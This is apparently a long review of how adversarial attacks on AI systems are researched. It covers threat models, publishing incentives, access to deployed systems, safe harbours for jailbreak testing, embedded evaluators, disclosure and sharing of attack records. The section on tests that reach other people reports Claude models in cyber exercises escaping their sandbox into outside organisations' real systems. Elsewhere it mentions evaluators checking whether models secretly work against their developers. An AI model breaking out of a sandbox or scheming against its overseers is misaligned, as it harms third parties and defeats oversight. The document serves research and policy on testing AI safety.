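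Loose terms also let researchers make unfair comparisons. Some papers compare a new attack with an older one that was given less knowledge. In one such case, Suya and colleagues gave the older attack the same kind of help, substitute models to practise on, and the newer attack no longer performed better. Its apparent advantage had come from the attacker's extra knowledge rather than a better algorithm.

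Apruzzese and colleagues found the threat models so varied that they declined to report any trend in what attackers are assumed to know. The term "no-box" was meant to add precision, but it has two meanings. Some researchers use it for an attacker who knows nothing, and others for one who can't query the model but has a similar model and part of the training data. A 2020 paper led by Fnu Suya described its attacker as having both "no access to the target model" and "API access to the target model" in the same sentence. Suya and two of his co-authors on that paper later worked on the 2023 review that set out clearer categories.

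Research on agents has a similar problem with "attack success rate". According to Baek and colleagues, success can mean that a model wrote forbidden text, that an agent chose a malicious tool or that something changed in an outside system. They want researchers to report these outcomes separately.

The inconsistency is well documented. It makes an idealised setting a less risky choice, because readers can't easily see how much help the attacker had, but it doesn't explain why anyone would choose one.

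### From incentive to threat model

A researcher who invents a defence needs to show that it beats the previous one. If both were tested on the same images, with the same limit on how much an attacker can change them, the researcher can compare their scores directly. That isn't possible with a commercial phishing filter if the other team never tested on it. The researcher therefore has a reason to use the standard dataset and accept the threat model that comes with it. Apruzzese and colleagues found that 80% of the 88 papers they reviewed used benchmarks, but that figure doesn't show why.

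Xu and colleagues (not the team behind the hospital study) presented a way to detect backdoors in neural networks. They said they left out other types of model mainly because no existing research showed that those types suffered from backdoors. If everyone reasons this way, neglected types of model will stay neglected. Research on neural networks may not fill the gap, because some gradient-based attacks and defences may not work at all on models without gradients, such as decision trees.

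A shared standard of comparison can also favour the wrong attack. Researchers usually compare attacks prepared on substitute models after an equal number of steps, but a real attacker cares about time. When Suya and colleagues gave each attack the same amount of time, the faster ones took more steps and some of them succeeded more often.

Novelty is harder to assess. A gradient method gives a paper more mathematics to present than a simple attack such as blurring a logo. Apruzzese and colleagues say that people typically see attack papers as more novel than defence papers, and they use this to explain why 72% of the 88 papers focus on attacks, but they offer no data on how reviewers scored submissions. Two of the papers, both accepted by leading conferences, also count against the idea that only new mathematics gets published. Chen and colleagues found that existing gradient methods couldn't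 be used directly against real speech-recognition systems, and relied on their knowledge of audio instead. Zheng and colleagues attacked commercial speech systems by educated guesswork.

Carlini told his audience that he cared less about whether a defence was robust than about whether people learned something from it. He wanted researchers to find assumptions that hold in practice but that few people have studied. On that view, realism is a source of novelty, so researchers wouldn't have to choose between the two.

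Many researchers suspect that high success rates are easier to publish than failures. In an invented example, an attack works on 20% of the products that researchers try it on. If they publish 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures, readers will see

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 69\%$$

and will think the attack works more than three times as often as it does. A researcher who expects this has a reason to give the attacker more knowledge or more queries until the attack succeeds. Nobody has counted the unpublished failures in this field, so the size of the effect is conjecture. Apruzzese and colleagues praise Barradas and colleagues for reporting failed attacks on FlowLens, a system that classifies network traffic. But Barradas and colleagues had built FlowLens themselves, so for them a failed attack was good news.

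Reviewers' demands depend on the type of paper, because a defence looks better if it stops an attacker who knows everything, while an attack looks better if it needs little knowledge. Apruzzese and colleagues found that attack papers increasingly assumed attackers with limited knowledge or few queries. They also complained that reviewers reject defence papers for assuming a weaker attacker, but gave no figures. Reviewers don't always do this, since one of the four conferences accepted at least two such defences in 2021.

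Researchers probably test a model on its own mainly because it is easier and cheaper. They can download a model and start work the same day, while a realistic system needs preprocessing, tools and accounts, and companies rarely give outsiders access to theirs. Rando and colleagues say that many researchers who study prompt injection simulate the agent's surroundings for simplicity, and that adding new tasks to the more rigorous test environments is expensive. These are experienced researchers' observations rather than measurements, but they fit the trend in the 88 papers. Authors moved to new kinds of data and released more code, while the share who built more than a model hardly changed.

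### Whether it is simply good science

Researchers with no career to advance might still choose idealised settings because these make experiments more tractable. Pajola and Conti found that changing certain characters made Google Translate produce wrong translations. As Apruzzese and colleagues point out, an outsider can't tell whether the fault lay in the model or in the software that prepared the text for it. With a model on their own computer, Pajola and Conti could have changed one part at a time to find the fault. They could also have repeated the test on the same system a year later, whereas a commercial product may have changed by then.

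That explains why idealised tests exist, but it doesn't fit everything researchers did with them. Someone who wants to isolate a cause has no need to claim that the result makes a product safer. Yet the fifty or more small-perturbation defence papers that Gilmer and colleagues counted had cited security as their motive. Tests are also of little use for comparison if one attacker gets extra help. And a test is hard to repeat without the code, which three-quarters of the 2019 papers didn't release. (Authors can have good reasons for withholding code. Among the 88 papers, one from 2020 used private data, and one from 2021 relied mostly on public data and code and described its method in detail.)

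Neither rigour nor easy comparison explains well how researchers chose their settings when they moved to language models. Both motives would have given them reason to keep attacks limited, for example by allowing only a prefix of fixed length. Rando and colleagues note that the field largely avoided such limits and went straight to attackers who may type anything. Interest in a new technology seems to have outweighed both motives.

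Researchers may also have lacked information about what companies needed. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues asked 28 companies about attacks on machine learning and found that they worried mainly about poisoning. The share of papers on poisoning rose in 2021. Apruzzese and colleagues suspect a connection, though the numbers are small and the rise could have had other causes. If they are right, some researchers will study practical problems once they know about them.

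Conferences could use their review records to separate these explanations, by comparing the scores of submissions that reviewers judged equally sound but that differed in realism. If the realistic ones scored lower, that would point to incentives. An experiment would give a clearer answer. Organisers could write two versions of a paper, one reporting a 95% success rate on a standalone model and the other a 20% rate on a copy of a deployed system, and randomly assign reviewers to them. Both versions would need equally careful methods, so that a lower score for the second couldn't reflect weaker science.

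Company security teams are another useful comparison because their members depend less on publishing. If they also test standalone models to learn why an attack works, that supports the scientific explanation, whereas doing so only when preparing a conference paper would support the explanation based on publishing incentives.

On present evidence, scientific merit does more to explain why standard settings exist than why they dominate papers that claim to improve security. Publishing incentives are a plausible explanation for that dominance, but the case for them rests largely on the opinions of people who work in the field.

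### Remedies and their uptake

The table pairs each suspected mechanism with a remedy that researchers have proposed.

| Mechanism | Evidence for it | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark brings its threat model with it | The use of benchmarks is documented, the motive mostly isn't | State what the attacker knows and can do for every part of the system |
| A new algorithm counts for more than a crude trick | Opinion, with some counterexamples | Report the attacker's costs, including working time |
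| Failures are hard to publish | Conjecture | Give credit for well-run attacks that fail |
| Reviewers want strong attackers in defence papers | A complaint, without numbers | Judge each paper by the purpose it states |
| A standalone model is cheap to test | The practice is documented, its cost isn't measured | Hold contests on copies of live systems |
| "Black-box" covers very different attackers | Well documented | Compare attacks only under the same assumptions |

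Apruzzese and colleagues say researchers withhold code partly because they fear criticism, so they call for a "just culture" about mistakes. Their example is DeepSec, a platform for testing attacks and defences that appeared at a leading conference in 2019. Other researchers found flaws in its evaluation, and the released code helped them find some of these. A team that had withheld its code might have avoided the embarrassment. The conference kept the paper in its proceedings, so readers can learn from both the paper and its errors.

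Code release is the practice that has clearly spread, but it was already rising before Apruzzese and colleagues made their recommendation in 2022. They don't attribute the rise to any conference or funder rule, but they do ask organisers to exclude the details needed to repeat an experiment from page limits.

Contests have also gained a place in academic research. Records from the phishing contest showed that a count of queries is a poor measure of human effort. In 2025 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, published the results of a public contest to attack AI agents. According to Baek and colleagues, the contest collected 1.8 million attacks on agents built from 22 leading models, in 44 scenarios modelled on real deployments. Few research groups could have paid people to make that many attempts. But contestants try to win under the rules they are given, so organisers have to set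 limits on queries and feedback that match those of a real system.

The other proposals show less sign of having caught on. In September 2026, Baek and colleagues were still asking researchers to state what attackers know, what access they have and how much they can spend. Neither they nor Apruzzese and colleagues name a conference or funder that requires such a statement. In 2026, a leading conference published Rando and colleagues' proposal to judge papers by their stated purpose, which gives the proposal an audience but doesn't oblige any reviewer to follow it.

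Journals that give credit for failed attacks need a safeguard, because anyone can fail by not trying hard. A journal could ask authors to show that the same attack succeeds once they remove the defence or give the attacker more knowledge. A failure against the full system would then be some evidence that the system resists the attack.

One conference could try a rule on threat models without much difficulty, but the rule's effect would be easy to misread. If the share of realistic tests rose there, researchers might have submitted their idealised papers elsewhere. An evaluator would have to follow several similar conferences and check whether the total number of realistic tests had risen.

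## Why deployed systems are hard to study

Even if conferences began to reward realistic tests, researchers would still need a real system to test. They would have to get permission from the company that runs it or risk testing it without permission. The system would also have to stay the same long enough for others to check the result.

### Closed and invisible systems

Apruzzese and colleagues sort AI systems by what their users can find out about them. Anyone can read the code of an open system, such as the driving software OpenPilot. Users of a closed system can send it inputs and see its outputs, but can't see how it produces them. Google Translate is closed but free to use, while other closed systems charge a fee or limit the number of queries.

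Ordinary users learn even less from an invisible system. For example, a network intrusion detector monitors employees' traffic and sends alarms to an administrator, who may block a machine the next day or do nothing. The employees may not know whether, when or why anything happened. Facebook's spam defences are invisible in this sense to the people who post there.

Chat products are closed systems, so researchers may be unable to tell why a forbidden request gets no answer. A filter may have caught it, the model may have declined, or the interface may have cut off the reply. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists this uncertainty among the obstacles that outside testers face.

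Building an imitation is also difficult. A researcher can safely assume that a social network uses machine learning against spam, but can't build a realistic copy without knowing how the parts fit together. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore suggest that companies publish simplified diagrams of their systems. Their own diagram of Facebook's four layers is an example. Other researchers can use it to see which parts to include and in what order, though they would still have to guess how suspicious an account must look before Facebook blocks it.

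### Access by invitation

The same paper proposes that companies assign staff to handle researchers' requests and set clear rules for bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. By early 2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all had bug bounties. But according to Longpre and colleagues, the legal protection companies offered mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account, and finding a jailbreak usually broke the company's rules.

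Some companies also ran access programmes, which gave chosen researchers free credits or deeper access to a model. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI helped applicants get in, and say that rejected applicants might never hear back. They base this on informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues. They acknowledge that this sample leaves out people who were deterred by the obstacles, so it may understate the problem.

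Most outside testing at the time used Meta's Llama models or OpenAI's products. Researchers could download Llama's weights, so their work didn't depend on an account that a company could close. Restricted access may therefore help explain why some researchers test an open model and draw conclusions about a closed one.

Even privileged access doesn't guarantee a realistic test. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had tested each other's public models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models because these would have interfered with the tests. This is a sensible way to learn how a model tends to behave, but it gives much less evidence about whether an outsider could get the same behaviour from the finished product.

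### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same. Both companies have since made agreements on very different terms.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named its first evaluator on 18 September. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun receiving employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four assessors.

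The table combines the companies' announcements with details from Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator and company | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
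| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| Faculty (part of Accenture) at Anthropic | Attack models and test their safeguards, among other work | Access and reporting still unsettled in September |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it may talk to |
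| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitor training runs and help to correct faults | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic and OpenAI had bargained over what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said both companies still wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports. Under the final terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing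 the redacted material.

Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Critics say OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise, and on the published terms they are right. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that they can't read the company's internal chat, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mother Jones, whose article discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects to OpenAI's power to approve team members in many cases. OpenAI describes these agreements as a first phase, so the terms may still widen.

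Evaluators with access may also have more material than they can read. METR staff and another researcher had six days on site to investigate OpenAI's agents after the break-in at Hugging Face. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

Most of these evaluators study whether a model misbehaves on its own. Faculty's work comes closest to testing attacks from outside, but no public plan describes an attacker who can send a few emails and gets no useful reply. Tests of whole systems are also harder to interpret. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says that moving from a model to a system, and then to several agents, adds many sources of variation.

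The law will soon require some access. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois law, signed in July 2026, that covers developers of advanced AI with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue. From 2028, these developers must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. The audits won't necessarily include a realistic attack test, because an auditor may be able to check compliance without attacking anything.

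### Terms of service and two American laws

A researcher without an invitation can buy an ordinary account, but in 2024 the terms of most leading AI products prohibited jailbreaks and similar tests. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing work in the public interest. They named only one case, to protect the others' anonymity. In that case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted images. The lost subscriptions cost hundreds of dollars, and bans on payment cards and email addresses made it harder to open new accounts.

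Two US laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or goes beyond what it authorised. How this applies to a prompt that tricks a model is complicated. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. Both laws also carry criminal penalties for some violations.

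Companies and prosecutors had used the first law against security researchers before generative AI arrived. OpenAI argued in its lawsuit with the *New York Times* that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking. That was a commercial lawsuit, though, and there is stronger evidence that researchers lose accounts than that AI companies sue them. But a university's lawyers may reject a project because of a small legal risk, and losing an account can also end a researcher's other work.

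These risks influence what researchers choose to study. Longpre and colleagues say researchers may prefer milder attacks and may test text output even when images or tool use would matter more. This would push them towards idealised settings even without pressure from reviewers.

In 2023 a petitioner asked for an exemption from Section 1201 so that researchers could investigate bias in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress, who decides on such exemptions, refused in October 2024 on the advice of the US Copyright Office. The Office reasoned that the obstacles came mainly from account rules, terms of service and the like, which an exemption wouldn't change. This reasoning suggests that much ordinary testing by prompt may not violate Section 1201.

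### The 2024 proposal for a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two voluntary promises. One is a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue anyone who tests its systems in good faith and follows its published rules for reporting flaws. The company would treat the research as authorised under computer-misuse law, make no copyright claim for bypassing digital locks and waive any conflicting terms of service. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

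Under the technical safe harbour, a company would try not to penalise accounts used for honest research, would offer a transparent appeal, and would restore any it closed by mistake. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Criminals could claim to be researchers, so the proposal would judge conduct after the event, and anyone who had broken the rules would lose protection. The company would also no longer be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. The authors suggest that universities or other independent bodies decide in advance who gets access. The University of Michigan already played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. The authors warn that companies could still weaken such a scheme by choosing only uncritical partners.

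Protecting researchers' accounts from bans makes realistic testing harder, because the risk of a ban is part of a live product's defence against attackers. For this purpose, it would be better to let the company's system close the account as usual, record when and why it did, and then restore the account. The proposal's promise to reinstate accounts would allow this, but a blanket exemption from moderation would not.

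The promises also have legal limits. A company can waive its own right to sue, but it can't stop a prosecutor or waive another company's claims. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. A later administration could change that policy more easily than it could change a statute.

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the authors found the wording somewhat ambiguous. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that many speakers at a workshop that October still wanted stronger protection. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that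 adopts it promises to treat good-faith testing of its own AI systems as authorised and not to sue. The safe harbour protects researchers only when they test systems controlled by companies that have adopted it.

### Products that change

Even with a safe harbour, the company may retrain the model, add a filter or withdraw the product before anyone else can repeat the test. Longpre and colleagues therefore say that researchers often need continued access to a fixed version of the model.

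Language models also give different answers to the same prompt, which makes changes harder to detect. Suppose an attack works 30 times out of 100 in March and 20 in June. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten, so the tester can't be confident that the product has changed. With 1,000 trials each month, the same gap in success rates would almost certainly reflect a real difference. The extra 1,800 trials would cost only 18 dollars at a cent a query, but the company might close the tester's account before they were finished.

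More trials can show that a deployed system has changed, but they can't bring back the old version. Companies may have saved earlier versions of their models, called checkpoints. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI gives its embedded assessors access to its model checkpoints. But to repeat an attack on an agent, a researcher would also need the agent's old instructions, filters, tools and permissions.

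Researchers can save their prompts, the full responses and the dates. Others can then check whether the researchers counted the successes correctly, even after the product is no longer available, but they can't find out whether a different attack would have worked better.

### Publishing a working attack

Saved prompts help researchers check a result but may help criminals just as much. Researchers have no settled rule about what to publish. Among the poisoning studies, Hu and colleagues released their code, while Souly and colleagues withheld anything that might help an attacker. Longpre and colleagues say that cautious researchers may share their methods only with close contacts, which prevents others from checking them and can delay warnings to the public.

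In ordinary software security, a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes after the company has had time to fix it, usually 90 days. This delay makes sense for a programming error, which a developer can often patch. A jailbreak can be harder to fix, because a filter that stops the reported prompt may miss a reworded version. A researcher who publishes after 90 days may therefore reveal an attack that still works, but waiting for a complete fix could mean never publishing.

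The harm from publishing an attack depends on what attackers already know. Phishers already use blurred logos, so describing the technique tells them nothing new. Deciding what to publish is harder when an attack is new and easy to copy. One compromise is to publish the threat model, the success rate and a description of the method, and give the working prompts only to reviewers who agree to keep them private. Readers would have to trust the reviewers, but they wouldn't have to rely on the researcher's word alone.

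Testers may also need to keep their prompts from the developer, who could train a model to pass those particular tests without making it safer in general. MINT Lab describes a pilot in which an outside evaluator tested a Google system without Google seeing the prompts. Google DeepMind staff said this protection would matter most for cybersecurity tests and evaluations by government bodies. If a test finds a flaw, though, the evaluator still has to reveal enough for the company to fix it.

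### Tests that reach other people

A live test can harm people who never agreed to take part. In the documented case from 2026, Anthropic was using Claude models in cybersecurity exercises that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the models reached the open internet and got into the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic disclosed in July that three organisations were affected, and it later halted external cyber evaluations for a time. The exercises tested AI as an attacker, so they did not measure how easily someone could attack the AI.

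In live testing, a boundary may fail even when the developer built it for a dangerous test. The outside organisations hadn't agreed to the exercise, and a promise by Anthropic not to sue its testers would not have helped them. The halt also shows that an accident can close off access for other evaluators.

Attacks on AI can spread beyond the system being tested. A researcher who puts a prompt injection on a public page to test one agent may affect any other agent that reads it. Poisoned text on the open web could end up in several companies' training data. Carlini et al. and Graf et al. avoided this by planting nothing on the live web, but they couldn't measure how much the sites would have blocked.

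A safer design uses invented customers, accounts that belong to the researchers and a page that only the tested agent can open. Researchers can also replace the tools with harmless copies, so a command to send money only adds an entry to a log. They should monitor outgoing traffic from outside the test environment, since a failure inside it may also disable the alarms there. Each precaution makes the test a little less like the deployed system, so researchers should report which ones they used.

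### What companies know and don't share

Companies that run AI systems could study attacks without staging any if they recorded the ones they received, but they have reasons to keep such records private. A published account may show attackers what works, frighten customers or help somebody sue. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, refers to 80 incidents that the state's attorney general says show a loss of control. Those incidents involve OpenAI's own systems misbehaving, but a company's lawyers could conclude that records of attacks by outsiders might also be used in a lawsuit.

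Security teams already share threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their methods, the weaknesses they use and the traces they leave. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) examines how to extend this to AI. In ordinary security, a trace might be the address of a malicious website or the digital fingerprint of a harmful file. For AI, it could be the fingerprint of a tampered model, the source of poisoned data or the wording of a prompt injection.

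If someone tricked an online shop's email agent into paying a refund, a useful record would include the hidden instruction, how it arrived, the agent's permissions, what the agent did, how staff noticed and what stopped the next attempt. Another shop could use those details to test its own agent. With many such records, researchers could estimate how often attacks happen and how much effort they take.

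Matching new attacks to old ones is harder when the trace they leave is text. An attacker can reword an instruction so an exact search won't find it, so Krawczyk and colleagues also look at ways to measure similarity. Exact matching would still catch many of today's injections, because most of those that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web followed a few dozen templates. An attacker who writes a new message for each victim would be much harder to catch.

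Public sources contain only part of what such a system would need. When Krawczyk and colleagues examined the AI Vulnerability Database, it had 40 entries for weaknesses and ten reports of concrete cases. One of those reports describes a real fault that involved no attack, in which a language model rated a neutral sentence differently depending on which country the sentence named.

The AI Incident Database is much larger, with 1,366 incidents by March 2026. It covers all kinds of harm, including car crashes and wrongful arrests. Contributors nearly always fill in basic details such as the date and the organisation involved, but often leave out optional labels such as the attacker's intent and the cause of the failure. MITRE's ATLAS is better organised for security teams, who can add its descriptions of attackers' methods to their existing tools, but it doesn't show how often attackers use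 those methods.

Many companies may keep no record of attacks, which would leave them little to share, whatever the law says. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 people who built machine learning systems, and none reported monitoring a model for attacks. The team recruited them through a freelancing website, and many worked on forecasting, where attackers may have little to gain. The interviews also predate most AI agents, so practice may have improved.

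Companies would also need to agree on what to record. *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) found that practitioners often confused attacks on machine learning with ordinary security threats. They also thought about the security of whole workflows, which most academic researchers didn't. Companies could therefore use a shared form to record what happened to each part of the system and let specialists classify the incident.

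### What money can buy

A large enough grant can pay for more queries, repeated trials and an isolated test environment. It could also pay for staff to answer researchers' requests or keep old versions of a product running, but only if the company agrees. Researchers also need the company's agreement to get diagrams and attack logs, or to continue after a ban.

Evaluators also face a conflict of interest when AI companies fund their work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least a billion dollars in evaluation over five years, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. The two already have a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide, evaluators opposed such ties in an open letter, saying that anyone embedded at a company should have no other major dealings with it. Independent funding would remove that conflict, but it wouldn't give evaluators a right of access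 to the company.

Laws can require unwilling companies to grant access, as Illinois will for compliance audits. Legislators could also protect good-faith researchers from prosecution and third-party lawsuits, which no AI company can do by itself. They could require companies to report serious attacks, perhaps to a body that removes names before sharing the details. None of these measures would permit researchers to experiment on bystanders.

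A researcher can still build the online shop's agent from a published model, give it invented customers and pay skilled people to attack it. This would cost money, but it requires no new laws or permission and puts no real customer at risk. The researcher would need a real shop's help to learn how its staff respond to the third suspicious refund.
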